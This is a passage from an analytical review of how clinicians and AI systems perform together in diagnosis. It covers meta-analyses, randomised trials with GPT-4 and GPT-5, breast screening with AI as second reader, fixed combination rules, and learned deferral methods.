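The same researchers had found a similar pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, all with three arms. They also reported how the combination compared with the AI alone:

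| Human and AI together, compared with | All tasks (g) | Tasks using images (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| AI alone | 0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) | 0.69 (0.23 to 1.16) |
| The better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | 0.07 (−0.22 to 0.36) |

Combinations can match or beat the AI on average and still fall short of the better of the two. Suppose the human scores 90 and the AI 70 in one experiment, the scores are reversed in another, and the combination scores 85 in both. The human and the AI each average 80, so the combination beats both averages, but it loses to the better one in each experiment. A negative result in the last row therefore means that someone who knew in advance which of the two was better should have chosen that one, which is not necessarily the AI.

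Whether people or the AI performed better alone made a large difference. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One experiment in the 2024 analysis shows both patterns. It used the same interface for three tasks, and the AI was 73% accurate on each. People identifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% with AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% with AI, still below the AI's 73%.

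Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. The AI's accuracy also matters, because people have more errors to correct when the AI is weak and more chances to overrule a right answer when it is strong.

Neither meta-analysis gives a separate estimate for diagnosis. The 2024 analysis mixes studies of doctors, such as one on skin cancer, with studies of students and paid online workers. The 2026 analysis took part of its initial list of studies from two reviews of clinical studies, but it includes only generative AI, which leaves out most of the software that marks mammograms and scans.

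### What clinical studies add

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 52 clinical studies. AI often improved clinicians' performance, but the pair rarely beat both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the AI's output at the same time than when they judged the case before seeing the output. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

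The advantage of simultaneous viewing is plausible, because a clinician who has already chosen an answer may defend it. But studies that show the AI's prediction at different points may also differ in their tasks, readers and AI. In Chen and colleagues' prostate experiments, radiologists did no better on the repeated cases when the AI's prediction was visible from the start.

The finding on seniority agrees with the PI-CAI prostate study, where non-experts gained more, but not with Yu and colleagues' analysis, where experience didn't predict who gained. A large gain for juniors also isn't evidence that reader and AI together beat either alone, because a beginner who copied every answer from a good AI would improve greatly without outperforming it.

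In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) show how clinician-AI pairs succeed or fail, using seven clinical data sets in which clinicians answered, saw the AI's answer and then answered again. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the paper's counts, show what clinicians did when they disagreed with the AI.

| Task | Clinician alone | AI alone | Together | Switched to the AI when it was right | Kept their own answer when the AI was wrong |
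|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Electrocardiograms | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Ulcerative colitis activity | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

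Clinicians improved with AI on all seven tasks, but clinician and AI together beat either alone only on the last three, where clinicians alone were already more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues describe the other four as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But on those four tasks, clinicians kept at least 85% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong and rejected most of its correct advice, so they seem to have relied on it too little.

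Clinicians beat the AI only if they overrule it correctly more often than wrongly, leaving aside the few cases where they change an answer they shared with it. In the bleeding study, they overruled it correctly 410 times and wrongly 649 times. For colorectal lesions, they overruled it correctly 954 times and wrongly 251 times.

The exact percentages may not be reliable. Five of the seven AIs were simulated, so the researchers decided how often they were wrong, and the study of spinal fractures used only 12 images.

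### Breast tomosynthesis

Digital breast tomosynthesis takes X-rays from several angles and builds a layered picture of the breast. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, pooled 13 studies with 38,565 patients. The AI alone had an AUC of 0.89, and the radiologists had 0.88. With AI assistance, neither junior nor senior radiologists improved by a statistically significant amount on any measure.

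Lyu and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which a reader and an AI that perform equally well can't improve each other much. Equal performance alone doesn't cause this effect. In the equal-variance model, ideal use of two unrelated sources with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.89 would give an AUC of about 0.96. Even if their scores had a correlation of 0.5 within both the diseased and non-diseased groups, the combined AUC would be about 0.92. If there was no benefit, either the radiologists and the AI relied on much the same evidence, or the radiologists used the AI's output poorly.

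The review may also have missed a real benefit. It compared pooled averages, which is a weaker test than comparing the same radiologists on the same cases. Only one of the 13 studies was prospective. Many papers didn't report full results, so the review took some values from published ROC curves at the Youden point, which may differ from the threshold used in practice. When a paper tested several AIs on overlapping patients, the review used only the best result, which favours the AI alone.

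### Advice from language models

A large language model, such as GPT-4, gives its advice as text, often a list of possible diagnoses with reasons, without a score to inspect or an explicit threshold for a hospital to set. The length of the list works somewhat like a threshold, since a longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis but also contains more wrong ones. Studies usually report a quality score, or how often the right diagnosis appears among the first three, instead of an ROC curve.

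*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. The two that measured diagnostic accuracy gave a combined risk ratio of 1.59 in favour of using the model, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to support any conclusion. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using it did not consistently do better than the model.

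Individual randomised trials are more informative. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use conventional resources, and half could also use GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, raters scored the accuracy of the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against them, and the next steps they proposed.

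The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions, but Sánchez notes that the trial tested neither explanation. The result doesn't apply to every medical task. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another trial, of 92 physicians, in which GPT-4 raised scores on decisions about managing patients by 6.5 points.

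A later trial avoided the problem of prompting by using prepared suggestions from GPT-5. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, assigned 97 clinicians, most of them kidney specialists, to diagnose difficult written cases with or without these suggestions. Each clinician could list up to three diagnoses.

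| | Right diagnosis among the first three |
|---|---|
| Clinicians without AI | 37.2% |
| Clinicians in the AI group, before seeing its suggestions | 25.4% |
| Clinicians in the AI group, after seeing its suggestions | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

The benefit is about 20 points when we compare the two groups, but 32 points when we compare the AI group's answers before and after. The comparison between groups is safer because the AI group's low starting point may be due to chance, or these clinicians may have made less effort at first because they knew they would get help.

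The clinicians' main difficulty was accepting good advice. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected only 85 of 178 answers. They changed just 1 of 69 initially correct answers to a wrong one after an incorrect suggestion. Unlike those in Goh's trial, the clinicians without AI had no other resources to consult, which may help explain why AI made more difference here.

In a third trial, by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources and 85% or 82% with AI, depending on the workflow, while the AI alone scored 90%. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes a further analysis of 58 cases from this trial. When the AI answered after the clinician, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. A language model that sees the clinician's answer may therefore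 not provide an independent second opinion, whereas software that analyses only the image can't be influenced in this way.

### Should the AI then decide alone?

If an AI is more accurate alone than with a reader, involving the reader produces more errors. In the kidney trial, using GPT-5's answers directly would have raised accuracy from 57.5% to 77.1%. The case for using AI alone will get stronger if AI improves faster than clinicians' ability to use it, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 are already old models.

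But a three-arm study may not test the AI on the task it would have in practice. For a written case, a clinician has already questioned the patient, examined them and decided what to record. Bentegeac and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about autonomous AI from such cases, which provide selected information about a single diagnosis. Most of the tomosynthesis AIs used only the tomosynthesis images, without the patient's history or other scans.

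This objection is strongest for systems that see only an image or a summary. Hospitals can give an AI the patient's records and earlier scans, which would remove part of the clinician's advantage. Clinicians' extra information also helps only if they use it. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment had information the AI lacked, but seeing the AI's scores didn't make them more accurate on average.

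Average accuracy also treats all errors as equally bad, though some matter more than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The AI alone misses 20 of them and raises 80 false alarms, so it is right 90% of the time. The reader and AI together miss 10 and raise 110 false alarms, so they are right 88% of the time. If a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, the pair is the better choice despite its lower accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest that in radiology it may be worth keeping a human who prevents rare but very harmful errors.

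### Errors that reader and AI share

A reader can catch an AI's mistake only by getting that case right. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals measure how often clinician and AI are both wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the AI in 6.0% and both in 1.5%, so the clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the AI's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075), about half the 1.5% in the example.

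They suggest rejecting an AI if it and the clinician share errors at more than, for example, 1.2 times the rate expected by chance. This seems too strict, because in their own example the clinician is right in 80% of the cases the AI gets wrong, so a second opinion can still help a great deal. The test is also impractical for most hospitals. By their calculation, even a clinician and an AI with fully independent errors would pass only 3% of the time with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000.

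Some overlap in errors is normal because some cases are hard for both clinicians and AI. In the colorectal study, which used a real AI, the clinician and the AI were both wrong in 13% of readings, about twice the 6% expected by chance. But the clinicians' first answers were right in 52% of the readings the AI got wrong.

When a doctor and an AI make the same mistake independently, it can also look like automation bias. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), an AI listened to family doctors questioning simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Much of the agreement with wrong suggestions would therefore have occurred anyway, and the difference between the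 two rates could be due to chance.

When clinicians and the AI make similar errors, the case for having a clinician check every output is weaker, since the clinician will miss many of the same errors, but the AI is no safer alone. A second AI may be an even less independent check. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed more from models' errors than two models' errors differed from each other.

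### When the reference standard favours the AI

A flawed reference standard can reverse the ranking of the AI and the pair. Suppose the AI is truly right in 85% of cases and the pair in 88%. In 5% of cases, an expert panel has recorded the wrong answer, the AI makes the same mistake, and the pair gets the case right. The AI would then score 90% and the pair 83%. This could happen when an AI has learned from the labels of similar experts. The choice of reference standard also strongly affected how CheXpert ranked against radiologists.

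A biopsy or long follow-up makes such a reversal less likely, so claims that an AI performs better alone are more convincing for proven cancers than for findings that only a panel can confirm.

### Who answers for the decision

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that, because regulations require human oversight, the relevant question is whether physicians perform better with AI than without it, not how they compare with AI alone. That is the right comparison for a hospital that must keep a physician in charge. But regulators can't use it to judge whether the oversight requirement improves care, and it gives manufacturers no reason to find out why physicians reject good advice.

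Accountability is still a serious objection to removing the clinician. *Generative AI and the clinical encounter* (2026) quotes Liu and colleagues' warning that liability becomes more complicated when no human takes part in the decision. Someone must investigate errors, compensate patients and be able to stop the system. That doesn't necessarily require a clinician to read every case, since a hospital or manufacturer could accept responsibility for the AI's decisions.

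Keeping a clinician formally responsible doesn't guarantee that they will catch the AI's errors. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them. Most studies measured short-term performance on a task instead of what happened to patients.

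## Combining reader and AI by a fixed rule

In most of the studies so far, readers saw the AI's output and decided what to do with it. A hospital can instead collect the reader's and the AI's opinions separately and combine them by a rule fixed in advance. The AI's output then can't influence the reader, and nobody has to decide in each case how much to trust it. How well this works depends on the rule, the AI's threshold and how often the reader and the AI make the same mistakes.

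### Rule-in and rule-out

Under rule-in, a case is positive if either the reader or the AI calls it positive. Under rule-out, a case is negative if either calls it negative. Both rules can save reading time, because a radiologist need not open a case that the AI's call has already decided.

Suppose a reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, an AI has 85% for both, and their errors are independent. Rule-in misses a diseased case only when both miss it, which happens in 0.20 × 0.15 = 3% of diseased cases, so its sensitivity is 97%. But a healthy case stays negative only if both call it negative, so specificity is 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5%. Rule-out calls a case positive only if both do, so its sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.85 = 68% and its specificity is 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 = 98.5%.

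In practice, reader and AI share some errors. If the reader misses half of the cancers that the AI misses, the share of cancers that both miss rises from 3% to 7.5%, and rule-in sensitivity drops to 92.5%. Rule-out sensitivity rises to 72.5%, because reader and AI find more of the same cancers. The table assumes 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom have the disease, and also shows the results if the reader repeats half of the AI's false positives.

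| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diseased people found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader alone | 80% | 90% | 800 | 9,900 |
| AI alone | 85% | 85% | 850 | 14,850 |
| Rule-in, independent errors | 97% | 76.5% | 970 | 23,265 |
| Rule-in, half of the AI's errors shared | 92.5% | 82.5% | 925 | 17,325 |
| Rule-out, independent errors | 68% | 98.5% | 680 | 1,485 |
| Rule-out, half of the AI's errors shared | 72.5% | 92.5% | 725 | 7,425 |

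A reader could also reach any of these specificities by changing their own threshold, so the fair comparison is with the reader alone at the same specificity. In the equal-variance model, this reader would find only 48% of diseased cases at a specificity of 98.5%, far fewer than rule-out finds with independent errors. With shared errors, rule-out finds slightly fewer diseased cases than the 75% the reader would find alone at the same specificity of 92.5%. The rule's only benefit is then that nobody has to read the 84% of examinations that the AI calls negative.

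### How correlation changes the joint curve

Mastrianni and colleagues developed a theory of fixed rules for combining a reader with an AI, where the AI's threshold is fixed and the reader's can vary. Earlier work often chose the best pair of thresholds for each specificity, but a hospital can't adjust a radiologist's threshold and a purchased AI's threshold together like this.

Fixing the AI's threshold cuts off part of the joint ROC curve. Under rule-out, only cases the AI flagged can end up positive. In the example these are 85% of the diseased and 15% of the healthy, so the joint curve ends at the AI's operating point. Under rule-in, every case the AI flagged stays positive whatever the reader decides, so the curve begins at that point. A hospital can also use both rules, with a low AI threshold for clearing cases and a high one for recalling them. In one of the paper's examples, the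 curve then covers only false-positive rates from 5% to 55%. An ordinary AUC doesn't suit a curve that covers only part of the range, so the paper uses the partial area under it.

To study shared errors, the researchers used copulas, functions that join two separate score distributions with a chosen amount of dependence. This let them vary the correlation between reader and AI without changing how good either was alone. They proved the following pattern for several standard copulas and for a wider class of similar ones:

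| Higher correlation between reader and AI | Effect on rule-out | Effect on rule-in |
|---|---|---|
| Among diseased cases | Helps | Hurts |
| Among non-diseased cases | Hurts | Helps |

Under rule-out, a case is positive only if both the radiologist and the AI call it positive, so the rule works best when they find the same cancers but raise false alarms on different people. Under rule-in, a positive call from either is enough, so the reverse is true. An AI that finds the cancers radiologists tend to miss therefore helps with rule-in but not with rule-out, where the radiologist would still have to call those cancers positive.

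### Tests on mammograms

Mastrianni and colleagues tested the theory on three sets of mammograms with known outcomes. They simulated rule-out by changing the radiologist's decision to negative whenever the AI's score fell below a threshold.

| Data | AI's AUC | Radiologist's AUC | Correlation, cancers | Correlation, healthy cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emory University, US | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
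| Karolinska, Sweden | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Radboud University, Netherlands | Higher than the radiologist's | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

In all three, reader and AI agreed more about cancers than about healthy cases, the pattern that favours rule-out. Models that included these correlations matched the simulated results better than models that assumed independence.

At Emory, radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 76.3% and a specificity of 76.8%. Rule-out with the strictest of three AI thresholds lowered sensitivity to 62.2% and raised specificity to 93.4%. The equal-variance model suggests that if the radiologists had reached that specificity by being stricter themselves, they would have found only about 48% of the cancers. So the AI improved the trade-off even though it was worse than the radiologists. With the loosest threshold, sensitivity hardly changed and specificity rose to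 78.2%.

The results were better in the Swedish data, where an AI threshold that cleared half of the healthy women raised the radiologist's specificity from 88.3% to 95.4% in the least dense breasts and from 89.3% to 93.6% in the densest. Sensitivity fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, because the radiologist had already missed nearly all the cancers that the AI would have excluded. In the Dutch data, rule-in, rule-out and the two together all outperformed the radiologist, but none outperformed the AI alone.

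These simulations assume that radiologists would keep their old threshold for recall. But in the example at the start of this section, disease is present in 1% of all cases and 5.4% of those the AI passes on, so radiologists would probably lower their threshold. That would regain some of the lost sensitivity but add false alarms. The radiologists' ROC curves are also uncertain for the American and Swedish data, because the researchers had only one operating point for each and assumed the curves had the same shape as the AI's.

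The threshold of a rule-out system determines how many cancers are in the examinations that no radiologist reads. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, a 2019 simulation, used 2,652 examinations and past readings by 101 radiologists. Leaving out examinations that the AI scored 5 or lower out of 10 reduced reading by 47% but excluded 7% of the cancers. Leaving out only those scored 1 or 2 reduced reading by 17% and excluded 1% of the cancers. The radiologists' average AUC stayed about the same at both thresholds, so AUC would be a poor guide to choosing a safe one. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* made a similar calculation from live screening data, and estimated that cancer detection would still have been higher than with ordinary reading if 56.7% of examinations had been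 left unread.

### Double reading and the AI's threshold

Rule-in finds more cancers but produces many false alarms. Screening programmes that use two readers limit false alarms through arbitration, in which a third reader or a panel decides the cases where the two disagree.

Suppose the AI from the example works with two human readers, each with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. One human and the AI read every case, and the other human settles disagreements. If all errors are independent, sensitivity is 91% and specificity 96%, so the group does better than any member on both measures. The second human reads only 22% of the healthy cases. Shared errors reduce the benefit, because the second human never sees cases where the first human and the AI make the same mistake.

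A programme that replaces one reader with an AI has to choose the AI's threshold. The obvious choice is the threshold at which the AI alone finds as many cancers as a single reader. *Implications for downstream workload based on calibrating an artificial intelligence detection algorithm* (Dembrower, Salim and colleagues, 2023) compared this with a threshold at which the AI and one reader together find as many cancers as two readers. The study used 1,684 screening examinations from women with cancer and 5,024 from healthy women, all from Stockholm, and weighted them to reflect a realistic share of cancers.

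| | Sensitivity | Examinations flagged by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 69.7% | 4.4% |
| Reader 2 | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Readers 1 and 2 | 78.6% | 6.1% |
| Reader 1 and AI, threshold matched to a single reader | 82.4% | 12.6% |
| Reader 1 and AI, threshold matched to the pair | 78.6% | 7.0% |

The thresholds differ because the two radiologists agreed so often. Reader 2 flagged only 1.7% of the examinations that Reader 1 had passed, while the AI, with its threshold matched to a single reader, flagged 8.2%. The AI caught more of the cancers Reader 1 had missed, but it also raised many more false alarms. To add as much as a second radiologist does, the AI can use a much stricter threshold than it needs when reading alone.

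Dembrower and colleagues emphasise that matching the AI to a single reader roughly doubles the number of examinations needing further review. Doing so also increases the share of cancers found by 3.8 percentage points. If 1% of women have cancer, that means about 150 more flagged examinations for each additional cancer found. This might be acceptable if arbitrators can dismiss most of the flags quickly, but not if most lead to recalls.

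*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study, shows that an AI's solo performance can be a misleading guide to how well it works in double reading. With its threshold matched to the first reader's specificity, the AI alone found 58.6% of cancers, compared with 63.7% for that reader. Yet double reading with this AI had a sensitivity of 74.6%, compared with 73.9% for two humans, at the same specificity of 97.9%. Arbitration rose from 2.9% to 4.0% of examinations. When the researchers matched the AI to the first reader's sensitivity instead, the sensitivity of double reading reached 76.2%, but arbitration rose to 5.1% and recalls rose from 2.7% to 3.3%.

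### What arbitrators do with the AI's opinion

Old records can't show how arbitrators would treat an AI that took no part at the time. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate cases. The study covered 45,602 women from two centres in the UK's National Health Service, and a Google AI replaced the second reader. The researchers followed the women for more than three years, so they could count interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screenings, and cancers found at the next round.

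Before arbitration, they counted a recall by either reader, which is the rule-in result.

| | Two humans, before → after arbitration | Human and AI, before → after arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers found at the original screening | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Sensitivity, interval cancers | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
| Sensitivity, next-round cancers | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |
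| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% → 48.0% | 65.4% → 49.2% |
| Specificity | 91.3% → 96.5% | 88.2% → 96.8% |

Arbitration shrank the AI's advantage in overall sensitivity from almost 10 percentage points to about 1. Arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, 80 of them for interval or next-round cancers. They often had good reason, because in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer location the researchers knew, the AI had marked the wrong place. Recalling such a woman might not have led to an earlier diagnosis, so the figures before arbitration overstate what the AI could have achieved. But in 24 women the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still overruled the recall.

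Simulations that count cancers before arbitration may not predict how many will be detected after it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion study, estimated that using the AI as second reader would raise detection from 8.7 to 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women at sites that arbitrate every recall. Warren and colleagues found no significant increase in detection after people had arbitrated the cases.

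The AI still saved time because it halved the number of initial human readings, although it increased arbitrations by 53%. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, total reading time falls by 40%. The increase in arbitrations depended on local practice. It was 142% at the centre that reviewed only disagreements and 22% at the centre that already reviewed every recall. Even a large saving in screen reading may free little of a radiologist's week. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, found that halving screen reading had a low to moderate effect on total workload, since reading one examination takes only 30 to 60 seconds.

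### When the second reader sees the first opinion

Some workflows let the second reader make the final decision instead of using a third opinion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested this in Strasbourg with mammograms from 220 women, who had 95 cancers. Four radiologists made the final decisions after seeing a first reader's marks. The marks came from an AI for a random half of the cases and from one of five other radiologists for the rest. A separate random split determined whether the second reader knew the source.

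| | AI first | Human first |
|---|---|---|
| First reader's sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First reader's specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Final sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |

The paper's abstract gives 85.2% and 79.5% as the AI's performance as first reader, but its results section shows that these are the final figures, after the second readers had raised specificity by 8 points.

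The AI's specificity was low partly because the researchers had set its threshold to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers. Matching the threshold to a single reader also produced the many flags in Stockholm. At a cancer prevalence of 0.6%, the researchers estimate that 208 of every 1,000 women would be recalled if the AI read first and 168 if a human did. Both rates are far above those of real screening programmes, probably because so many of the study's cases were cancers and readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

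Second readers corrected the AI's errors more readily than a colleague's. They also made more corrections when they knew who had read first, in 19.1% of cases compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. But they were also more willing to overturn the AI when it was right, dismissing 13 cancers that it had marked correctly and none that a human had marked. The AI read first in about half of the roughly 370 readings of breasts with cancer, so these dismissals lowered the sensitivity of AI-first reading by about 7 percentage points, more than the entire gap between the two workflows.

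The readers' scepticism also varied with the type of finding. They removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses.

### A majority vote on retinal photographs

Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, tested arbitration using labels for 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye from a hospital in Seoul. Three retina specialists and an AI had each labelled the photographs without seeing the others' opinions. The researchers reconstructed double reading from these labels, using the remaining specialist's original label whenever the first two opinions disagreed. This always gives the same result as a majority vote of the three, so accuracy doesn't depend on who reads first and who arbitrates.

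| Condition | Three humans, sensitivity / specificity | AI and two humans, sensitivity | AI and two humans, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 84.5% / 100% | 84.2–95.0% | 97.8–99.7% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 97.4% / 99.9% | 95.9–96.8% | 99.9–100% |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 98.2% / 100% | 98.5–99.4% | 100% |

Across the three possible pairs of specialists, each photograph needed an average of 1.02 to 1.11 human readings with the AI, compared with 2.00 to 2.10 without it.

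For macular degeneration, which damages the central retina, sensitivity depended on the specialists' thresholds. One specialist called 17.4% of photographs positive, another 12.5% and the third 7.8%. Sensitivity was highest when the AI was combined with the two who called the most positives. When it was combined with the two who called the fewest, sensitivity was no better than the human panel's. The stricter specialists were more likely to outvote the AI when it correctly called a photograph positive.

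A majority vote also affects the AI's two kinds of error differently. Both humans must call a case negative to remove a false positive, and both must call it positive to correct a miss. These specialists rarely raised false alarms, so they removed 64% to 94% of the AI's false positives for macular degeneration. They corrected only 3% to 30% of its misses. This supports using a sensitive AI threshold when the human readers are reluctant to call a case positive. In the best combination, raising the AI's target sensitivity from 95% to 99.5% increased the group's sensitivity from 92.1% to 97.3% and lowered its specificity from 99.1% to 96.6%.

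The main analysis used thresholds meant to give 99% sensitivity, but at this hospital the AI's sensitivity was only about 93% for macular degeneration and diabetic retinopathy.

The evidence that the AI can replace a specialist without loss is also weaker for diabetic retinopathy than it first appears. All three combinations had lower sensitivity than the human panel, by 0.6 to 1.5 points, and two of the differences were close to statistical significance. However, the three specialists' labels helped form the reference standard, which favoured the human panel. Two authors work for VUNO, which makes the AI.

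### Letting the AI decide only when it is certain

A rule can also give the AI some cases and radiologists the rest. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a system that Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested on 41,469 Dutch screening examinations. The AI produces a probability of cancer and a separate estimate of its uncertainty. The rule then works as follows:

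1. If the AI is uncertain, two radiologists read the examination as usual.
2. If it is certain and the probability is below a threshold, the examination is normal.
3. If it is certain and the probability is above the threshold, the woman returns for further tests.

The researchers compared several measures of uncertainty and chose the entropy of the AI's average probability for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest when the probability is near 0.5 and lowest near 0 or 1, so the system resembles rule-in and rule-out combined, with radiologists reading the cases in between.

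The thresholds were set on half of the women, and the rule was tested on the other half. The AI decided 38% of examinations alone, which reduced radiologists' reading by the same amount. Per 1,000 women, the rule led to 23.6 recalls and 6.6 detected cancers, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for ordinary double reading.

The AI's AUC was 0.96 on examinations where its predictions were certain and 0.87 on the others. Part of that difference is expected, because removing cases with middling probabilities leaves those that are easiest to rank. Comparing the AI with radiologists on the same examinations is more useful. Where its predictions were certain, the AI's sensitivity was 85.4% and the radiologists' was 88.9%, so certainty did not guarantee that the AI was at least as good. The test half contained fewer than 200 cancers, too few to exclude a modest loss.

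Under the rule, 19% of the recalled women would also have been sent for further tests without any radiologist having seen their mammograms. Verboom says that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammograms, and suggests that radiologists could review the AI's recalls. This would take little time, since recalls are rare, and the only mammograms left unread by a radiologist would be those the AI confidently judged negative. The rule would save less work on younger women with dense breasts, because the AI was more often uncertain about them.

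### Learning when to defer

Verboom's rule considers how sure the AI is, but not whether a radiologist would do better on the same case. Learned deferral tries to predict both. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to give each case to whichever of the two is more likely to be right. A simple algorithm for this has four steps:

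1. Collect past cases with the correct diagnosis and the expert's decision on each.
2. Train a classifier to make the diagnosis and estimate its own chance of being right.
3. Train another model to predict, from the same image, whether the expert will be right.
4. For each new case, compare the two chances and let the one with the higher chance decide.

If the classifier has an 85% chance of being right and the expert 90%, the expert reads the case. The method can also account for the expert's time. If an error counts as 1 and a reading by the expert as 0.10, the expert's expected loss is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and the classifier's is 0.15, so the classifier should decide.

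Training the classifier separately can make the combined system less accurate than it could be. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients, where the expert is perfect on the larger group. A simple classifier trained on everyone fits both groups badly. It would be better to train the classifier to fit the smaller group and have the expert handle the larger one.

Their solution is to train one network whose possible answers are the diagnoses plus "defer". The network divides a total of 1 among these answers, and training minimises:

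loss = −log(share for the correct diagnosis) − e × log(share for "defer")

Here e is 1 if the expert was right about that case and 0 if not, so the network learns to favour deferral on the kinds of cases the expert gets right. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the share for each diagnosis becomes its probability divided by (1 + the expert's chance of being right). The share for "defer" becomes the expert's chance of being right divided by the same number. If disease is 85% likely and the expert is right 90% of the time, the shares are 0.45 for disease, 0.08 for no disease and 0.47 for "defer". The system chooses the option with the largest share, so the expert reads the case, as the best policy requires.

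Evidence from medicine is still limited, and much of it comes from simulations. Google DeepMind (2023) reported that its deferral system, CoDoC, reduced false positives by 25% in one scenario based on a large set of UK mammograms. Most tests of learned deferral have used simulated expert decisions.

Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real radiologists' readings of the 324 chest X-rays in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Radiologists alone were 91.9% accurate, the AI alone 92.0%, and radiologists who saw its output 92.3%. Ordinary learned deferral, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached only 92.0%. Adding the option of sending a case to a radiologist who also saw the AI's output raised accuracy to 97.5%, with radiologists reading 38% of the cases.

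That jump needs confirmation. One of the best versions simply assigned each of 14 findings to the AI, an unaided radiologist or an aided one, without using any information about the image. It is surprising that such a simple list removed two-thirds of the errors. The result is also hard to reconcile with Agarwal and colleagues' own calculation, in which the best policy rarely showed radiologists the AI's output. The two analyses cover different findings and count errors differently, but they can't both be a general guide to when readers should see the AI's output. On two larger data sets, the new method reached 98.8% and 96.9%, compared with 95.0% and 95.3% for ordinary deferral, but the AI's answers and the aided readings there were simulated.

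Sun and colleagues also had to merge the radiologists into one average expert, because different people had read different images. But a hospital would need to know how its own radiologists perform. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) reports that systems trained on a fixed group of experts generalise poorly to new ones, and proposes a method that learns a new expert's habits from a few past decisions. For rare diseases, a few decisions will include hardly any positive cases, so the method would learn little about which positive cases that reader tends to miss.

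## What happened when AI entered routine reading

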